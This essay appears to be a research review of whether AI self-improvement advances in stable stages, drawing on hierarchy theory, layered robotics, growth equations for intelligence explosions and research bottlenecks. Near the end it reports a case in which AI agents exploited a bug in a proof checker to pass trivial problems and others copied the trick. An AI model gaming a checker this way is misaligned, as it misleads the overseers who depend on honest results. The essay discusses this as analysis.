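Simon also used the argument in reverse, to explain why nature contains so many hierarchies, such as cells within tissues within organs. Among possible complex forms, hierarchies are the ones that "have the time to evolve". No watchmaker is needed, because parts can come together at random and the stable combinations last. Many subassemblies can also form at the same time. Simon suggested, more as an illustration than a literal estimate, that each level might take about as long as the one before. Many-celled organisms, for example, might have taken about as long to evolve from single cells as single cells took to evolve from large molecules. This is the closest Simon came to a timetable of stages, but each level takes time because evolution works by trial and error, not because it pauses between levels.

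But a hierarchy can have other causes. In *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, De Domenico (2025) argues that evolution favours sparse networks with modules inside modules because of a trade-off among the energy needed for redundancy, error correction and maintenance. A system could become modular for these reasons after it was complex. Layers in a finished organism or AI are therefore weak evidence that it grew one stable layer at a time.

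More direct evidence comes from genetic programming, a method in which a computer breeds programs by swapping pieces of code between successful ones. Stern (2010), in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*, describes P. Angeline's discovery that the evolved programs contain long stretches of useless code, such as instructions to add zero. This code can still make a program's descendants more successful, probably because it makes a swap less likely to cut through a working block. Protection for working parts can therefore evolve without a designer, at least when random changes often break things.

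The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin (not the Turchin who listed levels of AI self-improvement) saw all of evolution as a series of new levels of control. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, he defines a metasystem transition as the integration of several systems so that "a new level of control emerges". According to Principia Cybernetica's *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, the original system first duplicates, and then the copies come under common control. For example, when many-celled organisms evolved from single cells, they began to regulate cells that had once lived independently. A coordinating agent that directs many copies of an earlier agent would have the same structure.

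Turchin and Joslyn (1993) arranged several of these transitions in order. Control of position is movement, control of movement is a simple reflex, and further levels of control lead through complex reflexes and learned associations to human thinking and finally culture. Principia Cybernetica's *Metasystem Transition Theory* tries to reconstruct all of history since the Big Bang as a sequence of such transitions, and then to extrapolate it into the future. But a single history can't show that its order was necessary. Some of the order also comes from the definitions, since nothing can control movement before there is movement to control. Later levels do need earlier ones in that sense, but this doesn't show how long a level must exist, or how well it must work, before the next can begin.

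The theory also contradicts the staged model on one point. Principia Cybernetica (1996) explains that after a transition, the level just below the new one multiplies. Once four nucleotides (the chemical units of genes) could code for proteins, molecules grew to many thousands of nucleotides, and once cells could cooperate, organisms grew to include more and more of them. The basic unit had to be reliable enough to copy, which is a form of consolidation, but the lower level grew fastest after the higher one had appeared.

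### Layers by design

In robotics, Rodney Brooks made a stable lower layer an explicit rule. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, was reacting against the usual way of dividing up a robot's software, with separate units for sensing, mapping, planning, carrying out tasks and controlling the motors. Information passed along this chain, so the robot couldn't run until every unit existed. Brooks divided the work by behaviour instead and set out eight levels of competence:

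- Level 0: avoid contact with objects.
- Level 1: wander without hitting things.
- Level 2: explore places that look reachable.
- Level 3: build a map and plan routes.
- Level 4: notice changes in the surroundings.
- Level 5: reason about identifiable objects.
- Level 6: make and carry out plans that change the world.
- Level 7: reason about how objects behave and adjust plans accordingly.

Engineers began with a complete robot that could do only level 0, avoiding obstacles. They debugged this control system thoroughly and never altered it. They then added a layer for level 1, which could read the lower layer's data and sometimes replace its signals. The lower layer kept running as before, so the robot could still avoid obstacles if a higher layer failed to respond in time. By 1986 the system had steered a robot around laboratories and machine rooms, although building maps was still a future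 goal.

Brooks's method is the clearest case of stabilising one stage before starting the next, and it resembles the staged model more than Simon's watchmakers do. But people chose to build the robot this way, decided on the levels, did the debugging and added each layer. The robot didn't improve itself. The older method shows that engineers could also divide the problem in other ways, though Brooks thought them less robust.

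The record of later robots is mixed. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, credited Brooks's approach with early success at moving around without collisions, but thought it had reached a "capability ceiling" with Herbert, a robot that collected drink cans from offices. Herbert was very unreliable, and there was no record of it completing the whole task without a mistake. Two other robots, Tooth and Rocky III, ran dozens of trials without failing. They also had layers, but their higher layers gave advice to the lower ones instead of overriding their signals. Herbert's task was much harder, so the comparison doesn't show which design was better.

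Soon afterwards, at least three groups working more or less independently arrived at similar systems with three parts. One part reacts to the sensors, a second chooses the sequence of actions, and a third makes slow plans. Gat argued that the number three was not a coincidence, because the first part stores almost nothing, the second uses a record of the past, and the third uses predictions about the future, and each needs a different kind of program. The similarity between the groups' designs suggests a real constraint on how to organise a robot. But this constraint applies to the finished system, in which all three parts run at the same time, and doesn't determine which part engineers must develop first.

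### Staged development in artificial agents

*Synthetic Cognitive Development* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2014) comes closest to describing the staged model for artificial minds. It starts from human development, particularly the stages the psychologist Jean Piaget identified in children, which begin with reflexes and lead towards abstract reasoning. It proposes that an artificial agent would also develop through relatively stable stages separated by periods of change.

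Weinbaum and Veitas attribute the changes to inconsistency in what an agent knows. An agent with conflicting knowledge could develop in many directions. As it resolves the conflict, its development becomes more constrained and easier to predict, until it meets problems that its current understanding can't handle. "Stable" here means that the agent's direction is predictable, so it can keep improving throughout a stable stage. They also accept that human stages overlap, and say that the predictable sequence of these stages is not a "necessary" feature of development. They suggest that children go through similar stages partly because they have similar genes and similar influences from parents and society. Artificial agents with different surroundings could therefore develop differently.

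Their strongest claim about layers concerns groups of agents that combine into a larger agent, as neurons combine into a brain. In most cases, they argue, the smaller agents must be more stable than the larger one, since otherwise the larger one is unlikely to form. To identify such a combination, they use a cluster index:

CI(X) = I(X) / MI(X, P − X)

X is a group of agents within a population P. I(X) measures how strongly the group's members depend on one another, and MI(X, P − X) how strongly the group depends on everyone else. Suppose two agents are each on half the time and always match. Their integration, I(X), is one bit. If they share only a tenth of a bit with the rest of the population, their cluster index, the ratio of the two measures, is 10, which marks them as a distinct unit. An observer could use a measure like this to look for a new layer in records of how agents interact,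 without relying on anyone's names for the stages. It could show that a layer had formed, but not whether the layer's abilities had stopped improving. The model is also purely theoretical, as Weinbaum and Veitas left its implementation to future work.

In this model, agents at all levels develop simultaneously, though the lower levels change faster. A higher level can therefore start to form before the level below it, though more stable, has stopped changing. Weinbaum and Veitas borrow an image from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon of a crystal growing in a liquid. Each layer of molecules provides the pattern for the next, so the layers form in order, but the crystal grows without stopping.

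Simon's other example of different speeds is a building whose rooms are well insulated from each other but divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room becomes almost uniform within hours, while the whole building takes days. The rooms settle first even though heat flows between them from the beginning. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable because its parts interact strongly within each unit and only weakly between units. In an AI system with this structure, the lower layers could settle while the higher ones were still changing, without any pause between stages.

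### When layers do not stay separate

All these arguments depend on parts being able to change without disrupting the others. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers agreed that hierarchy is essential to complex systems but thought the idea of near-decomposability was "a little optimistic". Connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so a weak connection can have large and unpredictable effects.

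Brooks's robots had a version of this problem. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers couldn't make even small changes to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle itself, without redesigning the whole controller. A lower layer that is stable only while nobody needs to improve it is a serious limitation for a self-improving agent, whose later discoveries may well include better ways to do the basic things. The imagined repair agent, for example, might find that its new planning method needs notes in a different format, and would have to rebuild the memory system it had already consolidated.

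Good boundaries between parts can make such repairs easier. In Stern's example, car makers replaced mechanical carburettors with electronic fuel injection without reinventing the rest of the engine. In a modular system, the connections between parts need to stay stable, but the parts can change. Returning to an earlier layer is then a normal part of improvement, which is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence of stages.

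A deeper objection to Simon's argument is that training can adjust the strength of connections throughout a neural network at once, and a skill doesn't necessarily have a compartment of its own. So an agent can't always set aside its finished coding ability, as Hora sets aside a subassembly, while it trains its planning. A single round of training may improve both, or improve one and damage the other. Developers can still save a complete copy of the old network and return to it if the new one is worse. Copying is easy, and it protects the whole system without dividing it into layers. The agent that saved itself after every edit needed only 1,010 edits and no hierarchy. Simon's argument therefore applies more directly to an agent's harness, where tools and memory are separate parts, than to its neural network.

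In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether there will be a single agent that adds layers to itself. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services that perform particular tasks, such as translating text or designing software. AI research also consists of tasks, so some services can help develop others, including new ones. This is still recursive improvement, but Drexler sees no natural role in it for an agent that transforms itself.

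Stable parts would remain useful in such a system, because a service that many others rely on has to keep working when developers change it. But dozens of services could improve in the same week, in no common order and without all being stable at any one time. Drexler meant the model partly to describe how AI development works and partly to recommend how it should work, so it doesn't establish that improvement must take this form. It also fits today's general-purpose models imperfectly, because a single new model can improve at coding and research judgement together, as Claude did. It better fits the company that develops Claude, where engineers, coding agents, automated reviewers and monitoring tools all contribute to the next version.

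## Steps between generations and the speed of growth

AI companies improve their models one version at a time, and each version takes months to build. A graph of the capability of a company's best model therefore stays level while the company builds the next version and jumps when it arrives. Whether these level stretches count as the periods of stability in the staged model of self-improvement depends on what causes them. If they all counted, every new generation would be a stage, and the staged model would be true almost by definition. Most mathematical models of self-improvement treat progress as continuous, so they leave out the level stretches.

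### Growth without steps

The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r is the strength of the feedback. If r is 0, better AI does nothing to speed up progress and capability rises in a straight line. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Between 0 and 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, always by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The curve then has a singularity, a date at which capability in the equation becomes infinite.

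Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote Forethought's paper on intelligence explosions, doubts anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Something will stop the real process first, but the equation could still fit well over a very large range of capability.

The exponent r comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

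Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β is positive and allows for ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the level of technology in this model grows more slowly than exponentially.

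AI changes the result by supplying the labour. Let A now be the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research, and C the computing power available. The labour is then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is fixed, this reduces to the first equation, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra labour from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

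Suppose λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. That doubling also doubles the research labour, which makes research about 1.68 times faster. If β is 0.5, harder ideas cut the growth rate to 71% of what it would otherwise be, and the net effect is a 19% rise. Here r is 1.25, successive doublings take 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1 and 6 months, and the singularity comes after about 6.3 years. If β is 1, harder ideas halve the growth rate, and the net effect is a 16% fall. Here r is 0.75, and successive doublings take 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 and 24 months, so progress slows but never pauses.

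### Which side of 1?

Estimates of the feedback's strength fall close to the threshold. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) consider a company whose AI has taken over all of its AI research. Because experiments also need computing power, labour contributes only a share α of the research input, and progress accelerates if λα/β is above 1. Their median estimate of this ratio is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance of acceleration at about 60%. They also assume that the ratio falls a little with every doubling and reaches zero at some ultimate limit on software, so capability in their model levels off only once, at that limit.

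*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. If L = CA, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the best AI researcher, and enough weak AIs could replace a strong one. Tadepalli therefore separates AI's efficiency on the research tasks it can do from the share of tasks it can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both exceed 1. The estimated returns are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations.

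Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough, while people still do part of the work, for progress to accelerate without growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and roughly calculate that each additional point would have to raise research output by 15%. Claude gained 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's engineers came to report being four times as productive. That is at most about 9% per point, below the 15% needed. The return per point seems to be rising, however, so this result doesn't contradict the more favourable estimates for full automation.

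Nobody can yet tell whether r is above or below 1. No value of r would support the staged model, because continuous growth has no intervals between stages.

### What a delay rules out

The earlier *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) treats some quantities as continuous although they grow in small steps, and lists this among its simplifications. Ord argues that the simplification matters a great deal when r is above 1.

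The argument starts from the fact that a feedback loop takes time to go round. If a microphone stands 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds, sound needs about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are too short to matter, but one round of AI development can take months or years. Let Aₙ be capability after n rounds and f(A) the gain from a round that starts at capability A. Then

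Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose every round takes a year. By any given date, the company has completed a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, so capability is still finite however steeply f rises. This is also true if the rounds get shorter but never take less than, say, a week, because the number of rounds in a year is still limited.

Capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it, so the generation times must have a finite sum. Times of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years. It isn't enough for the times to shrink towards zero. Times of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite total, because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms together, the next eight, and so on.

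The gains, however, must not have a finite sum, or capability would never pass a certain level. If both conditions hold, capability passes any given level after a finite number of rounds, all of which finish before the date set by the sum of all the generation times. This proves Ord's theorem that there is a singularity if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains do not.

Doing well on one of the two conditions can't make up for failing the other. Enormous capability gains don't help if generation times shrink too slowly. If generation times shrink fast enough, adding one unit of capability each round is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on.

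This limit comes from the delay and not from the level stretches. Ord also describes a smooth version in which the speed of progress depends on what capability was some fixed time T ago:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

During any period of length T, the speed of growth depends only on capabilities the system reached before the period began. Those are all finite, so growth during the period is finite too. In this version, capability can rise without ever levelling off, but a singularity is still impossible.

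### Three patterns of growth

Three examples, each starting from a capability of 1, show how strongly the speed of growth depends on how long each round of improvement takes. In the first, every round takes a year and adds A², the square of current capability. In the second, each round doubles capability and takes half as long as the one before, starting from two years. The third is the same as the second, except that no round can take less than three months.

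| Round | One-year rounds, each adding A² | Halving rounds, each doubling A | Halving rounds with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 after 1 year | 2 after 2 years | 2 after 2 years |
| 2 | 6 after 2 years | 4 after 3 years | 4 after 3 years |
| 3 | 42 after 3 years | 8 after 3.5 years | 8 after 3.5 years |
| 4 | 1,806 after 4 years | 16 after 3.75 years | 16 after 3.75 years |
| 5 | About 3.3 million after 5 years | 32 after 3.875 years | 32 after 4 years |
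| 6 | About 10.7 trillion after 6 years | 64 after 3.94 years | 64 after 4.25 years |

The one-year rounds never lead to a singularity. The continuous equation with the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches one after exactly a year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. Shorter rounds bring the stepwise version closer to the continuous one, and growth can be extremely fast even without a singularity. If the company completed a round every month, each adding A²/12, capability would be about 6.9 after a year and nearly 5.9 million after 18 months.

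In this example the rounds stay the same length while the jumps get bigger. Capability grows twofold in the first year, threefold in the second, then sevenfold, 43-fold and 1,807-fold. Someone who tracked only the average doubling time would see it fall from 12 months to about five weeks and might wrongly conclude that the company was producing new generations faster. For the same reason, rising growth rates are not a sign of an approaching singularity. In Ord's example, a measure grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential, but the measure would still be finite on every date.

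The halving rounds come from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* by Ray Solomonoff (1985), one of the founders of AI research. He noted that the cost of computing was halving about every four years, and expected this to take only two years once artificial computer scientists matched the human community in size. Ord turns the idea into a simple series. Computing speed doubles in two years, and the AI researchers who run on the new computers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, for a total of four years.

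Solomonoff's own version is continuous and also depends on spending. If a year's budget would buy a tenth of the computing power needed to match the human community at the starting price, the singularity comes after about 11 years. With ten times the budget, it comes after about four and a half. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but thought at least a hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed-up doesn't have to be exponential to produce a singularity. There is one if the tenth generation of machines is a hundred times as fast as the first and the hundredth is ten thousand times as fast, but not if they are only ten and a hundred times as fast, in which case generation times shrink as 1/n.

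Of the three examples, only Solomonoff's has a singularity, but its capability doesn't overtake that of the one-year rounds until about three weeks before the end of the four years. Most of its growth happens in those last weeks, when each round takes days, then hours, then seconds. The example is also least believable here, since nobody can design, build and install a new generation of computers in a few hours.

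With a three-month floor, capability reaches 32 on the date of Solomonoff's singularity. It then doubles every three months, reaching about 540 million ten years from the start. This growth is exponential because each round doubles capability. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would eventually become linear.

Ord thinks a floor on generation times is particularly likely and describes how an explosion might unfold if there is one. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over, generation times fall and growth is faster than exponential. When generation times reach the floor, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off near some limit. These four phases fit the idea of stages better than single generations do, because an observer could find their boundaries from the growth rate. But capability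 keeps rising through the first three, and a phase ends because a constraint has changed rather than because its gains have settled.

### Building time and settling time

In all these stepwise examples, the level part of each step is the time needed to build the successor. The equations don't include how reliable a generation is or whether anyone has finished testing it. Suppose the imagined repair agent's developers take six months to train each new version. The current version might still fail a third of its long jobs on the day they replace it, in which case there was a level stretch without any consolidation. Or they might make the current version dependable within a week and spend the rest of the six months waiting for the training run to finish.

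Developers can partly choose how long progress stays level between model generations. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that a company can use a doubling of training efficiency in two ways. It can train a more capable model in the same time, which makes the next jump in capability larger, or an equally capable model in half the time, which makes the jump come sooner. Forethought uses this to estimate how much retraining would slow an explosion. Once AI does all the research, software would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company would also have to halve its training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so progress would still accelerate, but less sharply than it would without retraining.

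Retraining delays growth more if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of the note's simulations, an explosion that would take five months without retraining takes 16 months if training runs initially last 100 days, and ten months if they initially last 30. These simulations let retraining speed up without limit as software improves. If each generation instead took some minimum time, there would be no singularity, though growth could still accelerate greatly before generations became that short.

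If each generation had to settle before work on the next could begin, as the staged model holds, the settling time would set a minimum time between generations. Suppose every round in Solomonoff's example needed an extra month to settle. The rounds would then take 25, 13, 7, 4 and 2.5 months, and later rounds would approach one month but never fall below it. By Ord's theorem, this minimum would rule out a singularity, but growth could still reach almost 12 doublings a year, which is roughly a 4,000-fold gain. Finding a minimum generation time wouldn't show that generations settle, because training runs or chip factories could also impose one.

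### Several loops at once

Ord's equation describes a single loop, but a real AI company runs many, lasting from seconds to decades. An agent can redesign its own harness in seconds, a better method of pretraining (the first and largest part of a model's training) takes months to yield results, and a replacement for today's chip-printing technology would take decades.

Overlapping loops can remove the level stretches. If a company releases a new model every six months and improves the harness by 2% every week, the whole system is about two-thirds more capable by the time the next model arrives. But a fast loop like this probably can't keep going without new models. Ord expects that an agent that kept redesigning its harness around an unchanged model would soon run out of improvements. Capability would then rise quickly after each new model, flatten as the harness approached the best that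 model allowed, and rise again with the next one.

That pattern looks much more like the staged model than a plain staircase does, because each flat part comes after a burst of improvement has finished. But the next stage still doesn't depend on the previous one stabilising. The company began training the next model months earlier and will release it whether or not the harness has stabilised.

Generations of the same kind can overlap too. If a model takes six months to build and the company starts a new one every two months, releases come two months apart, and so do the ends of the level stretches. But a model can influence only projects that start after it is ready, so its contribution takes at least another six months to appear in a successor. The time between releases can therefore be much shorter than the generation time. This matters for the theorem because a company could release models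 more and more often, by running more projects side by side, without speeding up its feedback loop.

The equations also reduce capability to one number, and the choice of scale for that number can change the shape of the curve. In them, every round succeeds, whereas a real training run can fail or produce a worse model. Perhaps the least realistic assumption in the three examples is that the rule for gains never changes. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a change in the rule could turn an acceleration into a temporary "growth spurt". If AI can improve only one of the processes in training a model, the others limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law), and the acceleration ends unless AI learns to improve them too. Progress could stall in the same way on a larger scale if a whole research paradigm ran out of improvements, however short the generations had become.

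## Why self-improvement might level off and restart

A research paradigm is a family of methods with its own set of possible improvements. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so progress slows as the remaining ones get harder. It can speed up again when someone finds a new family of methods. If AI does much of the research, self-improvement could slow and restart in the same way. These phases would be closer to real stages than the steps between model generations are, because the productivity of research itself would change.

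### Early arguments for limits

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives an example of self-improvement running out. A supercompiler is a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. Run on its own code, it might become, in illustrative figures, 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. It can make only the kinds of change its method allows. Yampolskiy therefore reserved "recursive self-improvement" for software that could replace its method with a completely different one several times, which no software could do in 2015.

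Even that kind of improvement might end. Physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter can do, and some problems have a best possible solution. For example, a program that plays checkers perfectly can't get better at checkers. These limits are either very distant or specific to one task, so they give no reason to expect a plateau soon. Small errors are a more immediate danger. A bug that does no visible harm can pass from version to version and combine with others, until one version breaks down or misjudges its successors. This is a reason to consolidate, though saving old versions only partly helps, because they may contain the same bugs.

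Yampolskiy also describes a "Munchausen obstacle", the possibility that a system understands itself at first but loses that ability as it becomes more complex. This matters for the staged model, which starts with agents examining themselves. However, an improver doesn't need to understand the whole system. People have improved neural networks for years by changing one thing and testing the result, while understanding little of what happens inside them.

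The same paper goes further and attempts to prove that a program can't improve itself. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The proof treats the rewriting as part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. This works only if everything a program might become counts as something it can already do. By that standard, AlphaZero could play chess and Go at a superhuman level before it had learned them by playing against itself.

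Yampolskiy's hypothesis, RSI Convergence Theory, is that all self-improving systems that aim at superintelligence will end up with the same architecture. He reasoned that if intelligence has an upper limit, they will all reach it and then shorten their code to run faster, arriving at the smallest program with that level of ability. They might not converge if intelligence has no limit, if several programs are equally small, or if each system adapts to a different environment. Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't support a fixed order of stages, because Yampolskiy expected the systems to reach the same architecture by different routes.

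### Burtsev's reproduction number

Mikhail Burtsev, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how self-improvement can strengthen, fade and start again. In the model, x is AI's research capability, measured on a logarithmic scale by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of research tasks. Three quantities determine what a small rise in x does to later research:

- The recursive gain, a, is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
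- The share χ is how much of that gain survives the development pipeline. Some is lost when an AI's idea fails its tests, waits too long for review or never gets into the next model.
- The hardness, σ, is how quickly further improvements become more difficult to find.

Burtsev combines them into a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/σ

When R is above 1, a small gain in research ability leads to further gains larger than itself, so improvement is self-amplifying. When R is below 1, the effects of each gain weaken from one development cycle to the next. Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold.

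A company could have a high χ even with many people involved, provided they evaluate and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. A fully autonomous agent would have a low χ if its changes kept failing their tests.

To see how R changes over time, Burtsev sets current capability at 0 and the limit of the current paradigm, X, at 1, and assumes

χ = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)) and σ = β/(X − x)

so that R = χa(X − x)/β. Half the potential gain survives at the start, and k sets how fast that share rises as AI improves. The exponent β sets how sharply research gets harder as x approaches X. One factor in R therefore grows while another shrinks, so R can rise above 1 and later fall below it.

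In Burtsev's "weak supercritical" scenario, a is 3, β is 2 and k is 10. When capability x is 0.2, raising it by 0.01 makes research about 2.6% more productive through better AI and 2.5% less productive because ideas are harder to find. The first effect is slightly larger, so R is just above 1. By x = 0.5, the same rise adds about 3% to productivity through better AI, but harder-to-find ideas reduce it by 4%.

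The model also gives the speed of progress. Leaving out the delay before a gain returns to research, the speed relative to its starting value is

(1 − x/X)^β × [(1 + e^(kx))/2]^(a/k)

The first factor is the growing difficulty of research and the second is the accumulated help from AI. For the weak scenario they give these values:

| Capability x | Surviving share χ | R | Speed compared with the start |
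|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

R is above 1 only from about x = 0.11 to x = 0.30, and over that range the speed rises by less than 2%, so anyone watching capability alone would probably miss the self-amplifying regime. An R below 1 means that progress is slowing down, but a plateau may still be far away. At x = 0.5, progress is still about nine-tenths as fast as at the start. At x = 0.8 the speed is 0.36, and because x is logarithmic, the cost of research tasks is still falling exponentially, at about a third of the original rate. Progress nearly stops only when x gets close to 1.

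### A new paradigm in the model

A new architecture, training method or theoretical insight can raise X. If one raises it to 1.5 when x is 0.5, R jumps from 0.74 to about 1.49 and the speed rises from 0.91 to 1.62. Self-amplification then continues until x is about 0.83. Burtsev expects that successive paradigms could produce several separate episodes like this, each ending as its opportunities run out.

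How much this looks like a series of stages depends on when the new paradigm arrives. If it arrives at x = 0.5, progress has slowed by only 9%, which an observer could easily mistake for noise. If it arrives at x = 0.8, the speed has fallen to 0.36 and then jumps to 1.95, more than five times as fast. If X increases steadily as researchers add one improvement after another, R may never fall below 1, in which case there are no separate stages.

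The restart never depends on the earlier gains having settled. The new paradigm could arrive while developers are still repairing faults in the old one. The model also doesn't explain where the new paradigm comes from, because changes in X come from outside the model.

Burtsev compares several strengths of feedback within a single paradigm. In these scenarios, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level competence, is at x = 0.5 and superintelligence is at x = 0.8. Burtsev assumes that gains take half a year to feed back into research.

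| Scenario | Recursive gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 52.79 |
| Weak supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.11 | 8.40 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.29 | 4.50 | 0.45 |

The differences between the rows are more useful than the dates themselves, which are not forecasts. Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys in which experts expected AGI around 2050, and chose a, β and k to illustrate different patterns, because nobody has measured them directly. With smooth scaling, R never comes near 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years sooner than with no feedback. In the rapid transition, AI reaches human level and then superintelligence during one self-amplifying episode, without levelling off in between. Any slowdown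 would come after that episode.

A paradigm could also stop producing gains at one company while still producing them across the field. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number (R) of 0.7 from their own work, and each passes improvements to the other with a strength of 0.4. Their combined R is 1.1, so gains amplify across the pair, although neither company could sustain this alone. If one company's models stall, that is therefore weak evidence that its paradigm has reached its limit.

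### What could use up a paradigm

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind list bottlenecks that could hold up progress for years, along with possible ways around each. They leave open which ones would stop progress and which would only slow it.

The best-known reason self-improvement might level off is a shortage of data. Developers are training models on text faster than people write it, and by one estimate they will run out of high-quality text later this decade. In Burtsev's terms, this puts X closer. Repeatedly training models on their own unselected output leads to a plateau and can even make them worse. But a model can use extra computing time to improve its answers, and developers can train the next model on the best of them, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. Models can also learn from simulations and from acting in the world. Where these methods work, a company can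 use more computing power to produce more data.

Research may also get harder as a field matures, which corresponds to a rising σ. Maintaining Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Automation could offset this for a while. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, then after about 15 months a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost. They would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and larger experiments take longer and cost more.

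Faulty evaluation can make a self-improvement loop fail even when good improvements remain. In a case study described by Genewein and colleagues, AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. A self-improvement loop that relied on this checker would keep changes that made no agent better at mathematics, so much of the potential gain would be lost in the pipeline. If χ fell from 0.88 to 0.5 at x = 0.2 in the weak scenario, R would drop from 1.06 to 0.6.

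AI could help write new tests, or developers could judge systems by open-ended achievements such as scientific discoveries, though these give slow and infrequent feedback. Better tests would restart progress without any new paradigm. A stall caused by inadequate tests fits the staged model better than one caused by a lack of ideas, because progress would wait until developers could tell which gains were real.

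The most speculative bottleneck is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, one of the team. AI trained mainly on human writing might recombine human concepts very well but be unable to form fundamentally new ones. On this view, a model trained on an equally large amount of pre-Newtonian science would probably never reach general relativity. AI has already gone beyond known results, for example by proving that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. This is evidence against a crude version of the hypothesis, though a proof can be new without requiring a new basic concept. If the barrier exists, large groups of AIs might still achieve far more than a single one. Learning directly from the physical world might remove the barrier, but progress could then go no faster than physical experiments allow.

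### How earlier paradigms gave way

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander lists the main steps towards today's language models, including deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017 and, in 2024, models that reason at length before answering. Researchers have studied the last two closely enough to ask whether progress levelled off before each one.

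The transformer caused no obvious break in the pace of progress. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), it was equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in computing power, while all algorithmic improvements over nine years were equivalent to about a 20,000-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer's share is a fifth of the total, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. This may understate its importance, because the transformer also made it easier to use much larger amounts of computing power.

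Reasoning models made a clearer difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted progress best on three of four measures. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This is good evidence of a real boundary, but progress had not levelled off before it. Several other changes, including more reinforcement learning, came within the same few months, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The three measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and the fourth showed no acceleration.

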